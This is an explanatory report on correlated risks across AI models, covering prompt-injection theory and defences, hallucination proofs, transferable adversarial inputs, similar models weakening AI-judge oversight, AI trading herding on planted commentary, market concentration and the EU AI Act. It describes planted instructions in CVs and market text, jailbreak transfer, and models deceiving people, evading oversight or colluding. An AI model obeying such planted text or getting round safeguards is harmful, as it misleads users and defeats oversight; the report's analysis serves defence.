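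Most of these studies follow one line of models, each learning from the last. On the web, many companies' models add to the same pool of text. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats this as an epidemic in which models and text collections infect one another, and finds that detecting synthetic text matters more than any other factor. Its inputs are illustrative, and its experiments use single chains of GPT-2, a model from 2019. No one has yet measured how quickly rare cases disappear from a pool that many developers share. If they do disappear, models from separate companies will have the same gaps.

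## Which weaknesses follow from how language models work?

Some weaknesses appear in models from many developers even when no model inherited them from another. Models follow instructions planted in text they were only meant to read. They also produce confident false statements, and certain altered inputs cause errors in models that different teams trained separately. Researchers have tried to prove that each of these weaknesses is built in. Every proof concerns an idealised model, so how well it applies to a real product depends on how closely the product resembles that model.

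### Instructions and data in one sequence

Suppose a recruiter's software sends a language model a single sequence of tokens containing an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. If the CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

A standard transformer has no built-in record of who wrote each token. The word "approve" starts with the same list of numbers in the recruiter's instruction as in the CV. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the score that attention computes for a pair of tokens as:

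score = hᵢ · hⱼ / √d

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the current lists of numbers for the two tokens, and d is the length of each list. Nothing in the formula depends on the source of either token, so the model has to infer from wording and context which text to obey.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection differs from older flaws that look similar. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands written in SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can write text that the database runs as a command. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate so that the database never treats it as a command.

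The fix works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour genuine instructions, or mark which text is data, but they are adding a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges. He advises limiting the damage with ordinary software outside the model, and avoiding language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

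That argument describes a mechanism but is not a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) claim to give one in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Their idealised model processes trusted and untrusted tokens through the same layers, with no permanent mark of where each came from, and uses the result to decide, for example, whether to refuse a request or use a tool. They argue that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that these decisions depend on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it.

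One step in the proof asks how well anyone could tell, from a token's internal representation, whether its source was trusted. If both kinds of token are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is:

error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when trusted and untrusted tokens have the same distribution of representations and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best detector misjudges 1% of tokens. According to the proof, untrusted text also feeds into the same sums that produce the model's decisions, and a finite amount of training can't check every way of encoding the same meaning.

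Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible in such models, but their theorem supports a weaker claim. The overlap is obvious for the numbers a token starts with, but they only assume it in the deeper layers, where decisions take shape. The lack of a guarantee also means only that nobody can certify that a model won't fail, not that it will. And their security property is not quite the same as resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted command, however encoded, would satisfy it under their narrow definition of "same meaning".

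The theorem also does not apply to several designs, including separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, attention that blocks untrusted tokens from influencing decisions, and outside software that authorises actions. A complete product that uses one of these designs can therefore fall outside the theorem.

Pant and colleagues compare the problem to computer memory, where programs and data are stored together, which let attackers pass off data as code. Containing that flaw took about three decades of layered defences, including a hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code. The comparison also gives some support to optimists, because engineers eventually added a boundary to machines built without one.

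### How well do marked inputs work?

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models carry out a stray instruction placed among their instructions but ignore it when it is placed in the data. No model tested did this reliably. Rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model's input layer instead. Their method groups the numbers for each data token into pairs and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a rotation of 90 degrees. "Approve" in a CV therefore enters the model as different numbers from "approve" in an instruction. They trained six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on ordinary tasks, without attack examples. For comparison, they trained standard versions in which special tokens and a written explanation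 marked the data. The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded, averaged across the six models.

| Test set | Standard model with marked data | With rotated data tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA-code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ-ID | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ-OOD | 45% | 36% |

The averages don't show the large differences between models. On StruQ-OOD, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Three other models improved by less than 4 percentage points, and Llama 2 7B got worse.

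With the rotation, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens before the model's first layer. The rotation also directly affected behaviour, since the model followed planted text almost twice as often when the researchers represented it with the same numbers as ordinary instructions. But the model still followed many planted instructions with the rotation in place, so a model can contain full information about where tokens came from and still act on the wrong ones. The difficulty of identifying the source, which is central to Pant and colleagues' proof, is therefore only part of the problem.

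Zhang and colleagues went further by building the source into attention itself. The application labels each token as the operator's instruction, the model's own earlier output, the user's input or outside content. The score becomes:

score = hᵢ · hⱼ / √d + b(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the labels, and b is a number the model learns in training for each pair of labels. b becomes strongly negative when the model's own output draws on outside content. Attention exponentiates the scores, so a b of −3 would multiply a token's weight by about 0.05 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Outside content would still have some influence, which the model needs in order to summarise a document.

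The developers report that planted instructions almost never succeeded on four datasets, including kinds that were not in the model's training data. The defence also held when testers had full access to the weights, and the model remained about as useful as before. These are the developers' own results, and Pant and colleagues note that others have broken many published defences within weeks. The defence also depends on the application labelling every token correctly.

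An outside test suggests that separation can reduce accuracy. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) evaluated released models that used the rotation method or a related one. These models were already so well protected that the paper's own defence added nothing, but the protection lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 11.4 percentage points. Zverev and colleagues had found little loss of usefulness on their own tests. In models without this training, the paper's defence, which changes only how software splits text into tokens, cut the success rate of one class of attack from 98.0% to 66.6% without that loss of accuracy.

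Many firms rent a model and can't retrain it. *ResumeShield* (2026) calls separation through training the strongest evidence that the approach works, but notes that it requires being able to train the model. *LTBD* (2026) learns boundary markers for the input instead, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Firms that can't do that either must rely on written labels and warnings. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary".

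Labels also can't settle every case. Zverev and colleagues studied single exchanges in which the software can identify which text is data. But when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a downloaded manual, the agent is supposed to act on outside text, and a label won't show which steps the user would approve. Labeled text can also be false. A CV can mislead a model just by listing a degree the candidate never earned.

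### Why prediction produces falsehoods

A model can also state falsehoods that nobody planted. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if all its training text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule and work out sums it has never seen.

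Birthdays are also arbitrary. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you picked one of the 1,000 at random, there would be a 20% chance that the other 999 didn't include that person's birthday. So about 20% of the birthday statements in new text should also be about birthdays the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

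The proof assumes that the model is nearly calibrated. A model is calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in real text. About 20% of a nearly calibrated model's birthday statements must be about birthdays missing from its training text. The model has no information about which of the 365 possible dates is right for each of these people, so almost all of those statements will be false.

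Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of falsehoods ≥ M − C − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Suppose a model is trained on a million documents, 20% of the training statements give a fact that appears only once, and a million false statements are possible for every true one. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 19.3% of its statements of this type are false.

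But with only 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term alone is 0.82, so the bound is uninformative for birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a version that covers them in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If there are 100 million training examples and 20% of them are the only mention of a person's birthday, their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for a calibrated model. They also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

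Neither proof depends on the transformer, so another architecture trained to match the same text would face the same limit. But the 2023 proof assumes a simplified, unchanging world in which each document contains at most one fact and the model receives no prompt. It also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real habits can break that assumption, since a model could correctly guess the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if some unseen facts can be much more common than others, the bound can become uninformative once the training text is large enough.

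The bound also can't give the error rate of a commercial model. According to *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the calibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often impossible to observe. The paper also found that the effect of each term varied widely with the model's type, size and data.

The theorem does not explain some of the best-known falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after they submitted court cases that an AI system had invented. Titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so the proof does not show that models must invent them. The same is true of any court case that many documents mention. The theorem also does not explain errors about a document included in the model's input. These mistakes must have another cause, such as a network too small to store all its training data.

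### Why models guess

A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it isn't calibrated, because it declines far more often than the people who wrote the training text. They therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. Post-training can make a model less calibrated. In one published comparison, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

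Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Suppose a test has 100 questions. One model answers the 70 it knows and declines the other 30, so it scores 70. A second model knows the same 70 answers, guesses on the rest and gets 10 of them right. It scores 80 and ranks higher, although it has made 20 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Most developers compete on the same benchmarks, so separate training pipelines share this incentive to guess.

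They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the first model still scores 70 and the second drops to 60. At 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

However, even if a model's confidence is accurate, the answers it gives when just over 90% sure will be wrong almost one time in ten. A stricter threshold for answering would prevent some of these errors but leave more questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work on a broader trade-off: for many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A pharmacy could accept a tool that answers a short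 list of questions and declines the rest, but people who want a general assistant may not.

Models that lack the same fact won't necessarily invent the same answer. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. In such a case, comparing two models' answers would show that at least one was wrong. Comparison would not expose a misconception that both models had learned.

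### Altered inputs that mislead separate models

Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier name the wrong object. The altered photograph often misleads other classifiers too, including ones with a different architecture and different training samples. An attacker can therefore make several systems fail together, even if they share no weights.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that tiny changes to an input can fool a model because it relies on patterns that predict the right answer but are easily altered. Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by ear shape or by a faint texture. Ear shape differs by 10 units on average between the two animals but gives the right answer only 90% of the time. The texture differs by 0.1 units and gives the right answer 99% of the time.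 Training that rewards only accuracy will favour the texture, and an invisible change of about 0.1 units can then reverse the answer. Any other model trained for accuracy on similar pictures will probably rely on the same texture.

The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures now looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled as a cat, for example. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The new network was right 63.3% of the time when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when the researchers always replaced a given class with the same other class.

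The new network must have learned mostly from patterns that people can't see. Goh showed that traces of the visible patterns could account for a little of the network's accuracy when the labels were random. But when the classes were swapped, the visible patterns pointed to the wrong answer, so they would have lowered the accuracy.

To study why pictures altered to fool one network also fool others, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with swapped labels. Those that learned more from it were also misled more often by pictures altered to fool the original network. This is what one would expect if shared patterns were responsible, though five architectures is a small sample. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns used by a robust network, one trained to resist small changes. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a much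 more robust network. The weakness therefore depends heavily on the data, and a different architecture won't necessarily remove it.

Their proof covers only classifiers that separate two groups of points with bell-shaped distributions, a much simpler case than deep networks or language. It shows that the most accurate classifier is vulnerable when the data vary much less in some directions than in others, because a small step in the directions with less variation can change the answer. Two models that learned these distributions perfectly would be the same classifier, so both would misclassify the same altered inputs.

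The explanation is also incomplete for images. Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that mislead one network without using such patterns, so some adversarial examples are quirks of a single model. His examples don't carry over to other networks, which fits the view that shared patterns make other adversarial examples carry over. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the patterns are real aspects of the world, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) denies in its title that they are. This matters for shared risk because a real pattern could affect every capable model, while an artefact of one photo collection would affect only models trained on it.

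For language models, the evidence is less direct. Pant and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Zou and co-authors in which added text with no relevant meaning made several models comply with requests they would normally refuse, so such weaknesses can carry over between language models. But similar post-training or a common base model could also explain the carry-over, so the experiments don't show that fragile patterns in ordinary text cause it.

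The subliminal-learning experiments described earlier offer some evidence against extending the image explanation to language. Networks with different architectures could learn from Ilyas and colleagues' altered pictures, whereas hidden traits passed strongly between language models mainly when the models shared starting weights. This evidence is only indirect, because learning a trait is different from misreading an input. A more direct test would remove suspected fragile patterns from the training text and check whether altered inputs that fool one model still fool others.

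Developers can reduce the weakness in image models by training them on pictures altered by whichever small change causes the most error, which discourages them from using fragile patterns. This training usually makes the models less accurate on ordinary pictures. The trade-off is not universal, since Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. But the training protects only against the kinds of change that developers specify in advance, and it is harder to define a small change for text than for pictures.

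### A grade for each weakness

The table grades the model and the complete product separately, because the surrounding software can sometimes prevent harm that the model alone can't.

| Weakness | Model alone | Complete product |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on instructions in untrusted text | Persistent in practice. The impossibility proof assumes a key step and exempts designs that enforce separation. | Avoidable by choice for harmful actions, if outside software limits what the model may do. Persistent in practice for distorted answers. |
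| Stating falsehoods about arbitrary facts | Unavoidable in principle for a calibrated base model, under the proofs' assumptions, when enough facts appear only once in training. | Avoidable by choice in a narrow product that declines other questions. Persistent in practice in general assistants. |
| Failing on altered inputs that also mislead other models | Persistent in practice. The proof covers only two simple groups of points. | Persistent in practice. Robust training reduces it for specified changes to images, usually at some cost in accuracy. |

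## Does scale make the shared risk larger?

The claim that scale makes shared failures worse can mean three things. More capable models may behave more alike. Training them may cost so much that only a few companies can supply them. And a flaw in a widely used model reaches more people. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, ten companies could sell equally capable models that all make the same mistakes, and a small, cheap model could end up in every phone.

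Strictly, scale means the size of a network and the amount of data and computation used to train it. The EU's computing threshold for systemic risk is meant to measure scale in this sense. Most research on similarity instead compares models by capability, measured with test scores. Scale and capability have tended to rise together, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements increasingly come from post-training, so a more capable model need not be larger.

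### Similar mistakes in exams

Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that allows for this. It compares how often two models agree, a, with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, e:

similarity = (a − e) / (1 − e)

A model gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Goel and colleagues calculate the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its probabilities, then average this over all questions to get a. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

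Suppose two models answer questions with four options each. Both are always certain of their answers, and each is right 80% of the time. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1%, so e, their expected agreement, is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42. If each model were right only half the time, e would be 0.33, and the same 80% agreement would give a similarity of 0.70.

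Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, and the trend was stronger in models post-trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement among accurate models, but some of their data came from the same leaderboard, so the two studies support each other less than they would if their data were separate.

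The similarity score can rise without the models learning the same mistakes. Two models that guess at random on every four-option question have a similarity of 0. If both then learn the answers to the same easy half of the questions and still guess on the rest, their similarity rises to 0.33, although on the hard half they pick the same wrong answer no more often than chance. Their errors now fall on the same questions, but their answers to those questions would often differ, which would show that at least one model was wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty is not a major reason for the trend.

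When developers use one model to check another, the check is less reliable if both make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. If capable models keep growing more alike, this kind of check will weaken just as the work becomes too hard for people to check themselves.

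The study shows a correlation. An experiment to test the cause would require making a model less similar to others without also making it worse, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The study covers only models released by early 2025.

### Seven models and 64 trading decisions

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models act more alike. They gave seven models 64 descriptions of a financial market and asked each how it would trade. The descriptions differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions.

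If an asset worth $120 sells for $100, a trader who buys because of the $20 gap helps correct the price. Ross and colleagues used regression to remove each model's response to that gap, and measured how closely the remainders matched across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average capability matched more closely, whether the researchers measured capability by exam scores or by users' votes. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference.

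The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging any number of such models would not bring the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 by the risk-floor formula.

The 21 pairs provide weaker evidence for the capability effect than 21 independent observations would, because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six observations at once. The reported p-value of 0.001 for users' votes matches an ordinary regression that treats the pairs as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The two measures of capability also rank GPT-5.4-nano differently, placing it third of the eight models in the paper's list by users' votes and seventh by exam score.

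We can conclude even less from the result about providers. The eight listed models include two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. An experiment with three such pairs could easily miss a real effect. Yet Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. Kim and colleagues, who had far more pairs, found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company.

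A higher correlation does not always mean a higher risk floor. Suppose all models respond in the same way to analysts' opinions, which adds 0.010 to the variance of each, and each model also makes independent random errors with a variance of 0.011. The correlation is 0.010/0.021, or 0.48. If better models cut their random errors to 0.002, the correlation rises to 0.83, but the floor is still 0.010. Ross and colleagues recognise that the floor depends on both the correlation and each model's total variance, but they report one floor for the whole group of models rather than separate floors for weaker and stronger ones. Their experiment suggests that capable models trade more alike, but it doesn't show that they have a larger shared error. Some of the shared response may also be sensible, since analysts are sometimes right.

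### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset whose true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest all ran on one AI model. With each of three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders grew. The monoculture helped here because the AI traders' shared judgement was right.

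In the next test, every AI trader received the same eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was mixed, it did little harm. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. After the true value jumped to 120, a trader who believed the commentary would have estimated the value at below 100 and sold at 100, when the right decision was to buy. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the error in a market with only random traders.

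| Model behind the AI traders | Remaining price error without commentary | Orders in the right direction under misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (2.0 Flash in the second test) | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 42% |

Sonnet, which has the highest capability scores in the paper, did worst in both columns. It did worst in the first because it placed smaller orders for a given pricing error. Three models are too few to establish a trend in the second.

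The trigger was a shared source of information rather than a property of the models. Traders running on twenty unrelated models would have read the same commentary, and in Ross and colleagues' formulas, mixing model families does not remove an error from a source all the traders share. The models contributed by tending to accept the commentary as true and follow its instruction, much as models follow instructions planted in a CV. People might have believed it too, but the experiment included no human traders. Synchronised trading doesn't require capable AI. Ross and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the market.

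### Newer models and larger models

If progress in AI narrowed what models say, newer models should make a smaller range of claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found the opposite in three of the four model families they tested. Their group, based largely in Copenhagen, gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, such as democracy or the Berlin Wall. Software then split the answers into separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. To measure variety, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species:

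D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that have meaning i. A model that makes four claims equally often has a D of 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, D falls to about 2.6.

Variety, measured by D, mostly rose with each new version of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models, but not with new versions of Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average D of the models, at 2,621. The top results of a Google search were still more varied, averaging at least 3,110.

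Larger models gave less varied answers. In a regression that controlled for model version, D, the measure of variety, was about 910 for medium-sized models answering from memory. Small models scored 219 higher and large ones 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large networks memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims, though they didn't test this. Newer models of about the same size gave more varied answers, so some other change by developers must have raised the variety.

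Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating the effect of size from that of general progress. But it measures variety within one model's answers, not disagreement between models. Two models could each make the same thousand claims, including the same false ones, and both would score well. The study also did not measure accuracy, so some of the added variety may be errors. Its results are compatible with those of Goel and colleagues, since models can make a wider range of claims and still miss the same exam questions.

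### High costs and changing leaders

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says a few companies dominate the market partly because developing a leading model is expensive, mainly due to the cost of computing power, skilled staff and data. The 2026 edition says the cost of training leading models is still rising.

The number of suppliers a market can support depends on its size as well as the cost of developing a model. Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and earns $100 per customer, after the cost of serving them, before a newer model replaces it. The developer needs five million customers to break even. A market of 20 million customers can support four such developers, and a market of 200 million can support forty. If spending on AI grows faster than the cost of training, the number of viable suppliers can rise even as each model becomes more expensive to develop.

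The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, counts 47 developers of language models, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models on the market grew from 22 to 453. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight, and a model typically held that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The OECD nevertheless describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

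Frequent changes in the leading model are evidence of competition, but they don't rule out a monoculture. If most firms switch to each new leader, they share its flaws until they switch again. A large number of suppliers doesn't rule out a monoculture either. The chance that two randomly chosen users have the same supplier is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. With 47 suppliers of equal size, that chance is about 2%. If one of the 47 serves half the market and the others split the rest equally, it is about 26%. The OECD notes that market shares for AI models are hard to obtain, so outsiders can't reliably calculate this chance for the real market.

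Open models, which anyone can download and run, lower the cost of entry and reduce dependence on a few providers. Buyers give up less by switching to an open model when the best open models are only a short time behind the best closed ones. However, a popular open model can also create a monoculture, because customised versions inherit its faults.

Concentration is easier to document among the companies that supply AI developers. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train and run most models, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. An outage at one cloud company can take rival models offline together, even if those models don't make the same mistakes.

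### One flaw, more users

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose a flaw in one model causes a harmful answer for one user in 100,000 each week. That is ten people a week if the model has a million users and 7,000 if it has 700 million, even though the model is no worse and no more like its rivals.

Growth in the number of users is different from concentration. If ten million people start using ten unrelated models, more people will encounter flaws, but no single flaw will affect them all. The 2026 report focuses on growth combined with concentration, where a few models support services in healthcare, finance and education at once. One fault could then affect several sectors, and a regulator overseeing only one would struggle to see the whole problem.

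One advantage of wide use is that a supplier can correct a flaw for all its customers with one update. But someone has to notice the flaw first. The 2026 report also warns that repairs after release disrupt services and that current measures have limited effect.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) summarises a survey that gives some evidence of how far this dependence has gone in British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the survey in November 2024. About three quarters of financial firms already used AI, and another tenth planned to within three years. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous. Foundation models accounted for only about a sixth of uses, so most of the sector's AI did not then depend on the large general-purpose models that a few companies supply. The share of foundation models may have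 changed a great deal since.

In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. The Treasury can bring a supplier under the regulators' rules by designating it a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten financial stability. Shelby argues that the usual tests of resilience would miss an important kind of AI failure because they measure how long a service is unavailable. For example, a credit model can keep answering every application on time while its accuracy slowly declines.

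*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurers could cover AI, states that most application developers keep a second provider ready to take over, and that each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways. Both precautions help when a model stops working, but nothing prompts a switch to the backup if the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers. The analysis also lists causes that could affect every provider, such as corrupted training data and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software.

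### What bank profits can reveal

*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) claims to have found signs of shared dependence in US bank data. It concludes that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled", meaning that banks make similar decisions because they use similar models, training data or suppliers. Its formula for this coupling includes the overlap between two banks' AI suppliers.

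But Kikuchi had no data on which models or suppliers banks used. The paper counts a bank as an AI adopter in any quarter when its official filings contain keywords from a list that includes "ChatGPT" but also "digital transformation". It treats banks as connected if they have similar total assets, and estimates how a bank's profits vary with the share of connected banks that are adopters. A rise in that share from none to all is directly associated with a rise of 0.68 percentage points in the bank's return on equity (its profit as a percentage of its owners' capital). For large banks the figure is 3.13 points. Kikuchi interprets this association as synchronisation.

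Higher profits are not evidence of shared errors. Kikuchi attributes them to banks learning from one another, drawing on a growing pool of skilled staff and benefiting as suppliers improve their products. The estimate could be just as high if every bank had built its own unrelated model and learned the necessary skills from its rivals. Banks of similar size also face similar conditions. The method removes shocks that affect all banks equally in a given quarter, but not those that mainly affect large ones.

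The data raise further doubts. Only 126 banks had complete records, and 41 of them were adopters. The main results table reports 24,270 observations, but the paper has profit figures for only 13,777. The tables for large and small banks also report 24,270 observations each.

Banks may well depend on the same models, but this study can't establish that. A direct test would compare banks' decisions on similar loan applications and check whether banks that use the same model wrongly reject the same people more often than banks that use different models.

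### Separating scale from market structure

Supplier concentration and dependence on one model are separate problems, and a remedy for the first may not help with the second. If a competition authority split the largest AI developer into three companies and gave each a copy of its model, the market would have more suppliers, but every flaw in the model would reach as many people as before until the new companies trained their own.

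If training became a hundred times cheaper with no change in what models can do, many more companies could afford to build them, and the shortage of suppliers would ease. But if those companies all trained on similar text in similar ways, any tendency of capable models to make the same mistakes would remain. Of the three effects, only that tendency could be a property of the models themselves. It appears to persist in practice, at least in exam answers from models released by early 2025, but nobody has proved that it must. The studies also link it to capability more than to size.

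Larger models cost more to train, but the number of suppliers also depends on demand, open models and who controls chips and data centres. How widely a model is used depends least on scale, since a firm can put a small model into as many products as a large one. Regulators or buyers could limit how many essential services rely on one model, whatever its size, though some services would then have to use a less capable or more expensive model.

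## Does the risk lie in the model or in its deployment?

The EU's AI Act treats systemic risk as a property of the model, so developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties regardless of how their customers use them. Critics reply that a model causes harm only once someone puts it to use, so regulators should look first at where it runs and what it can access. The answer affects who has to act, because a handful of developers can change a model before release, while thousands of firms decide how to use it afterwards.

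### How the AI Act defines the risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach many users or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build products on the model.

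Capabilities are hard to measure, so the EU AI Act's *Article 51* uses computation as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would pass that figure in about twelve days. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and change the threshold as technology advances.

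The EU AI Act states that such thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk. This one has already become less selective. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice on systemic risk assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 developers, but their statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years.

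The EU AI Act also takes some account of deployment. *Recital 110*, a passage that explains the Act's rules, states that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It adds that the risk depends on the model's autonomy, its access to tools and how the developer releases it.

The code is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow it comply with the Act. The code requires them to assess four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of possible sources.

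| Kind of source | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the model can do | 14 | Offensive cyber capabilities; evading human oversight; using tools |
| Propensities: what it tends to do | 10 | Hallucination; discriminatory bias; colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources: its configuration and surroundings | 13 | Access to tools or infrastructure; level of human oversight; number of users |

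Capabilities and propensities belong to the model, while most affordances are deployment choices. For example, skill at using tools is a capability, but access to a company's payment system is an affordance.

Capabilities still matter most when a developer decides whether to release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must set measurable risk tiers in advance and base them on capabilities. They should release the model only if they judge every systemic risk acceptable, but they decide for themselves what is acceptable.

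### Reasons to act before release

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts systemic-risk models with what the Act calls high-risk systems. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of how it is used. The foundation model underneath it can already pose a systemic risk during training, if it acquires capabilities that would let it deceive people or get around safeguards. Someone could also steal the model before the developer sells it. Kierans and colleagues add that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

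Some deployment choices are also irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and people who download them may remove the safeguards, so the last chance to deal with a dangerous capability is before publication.

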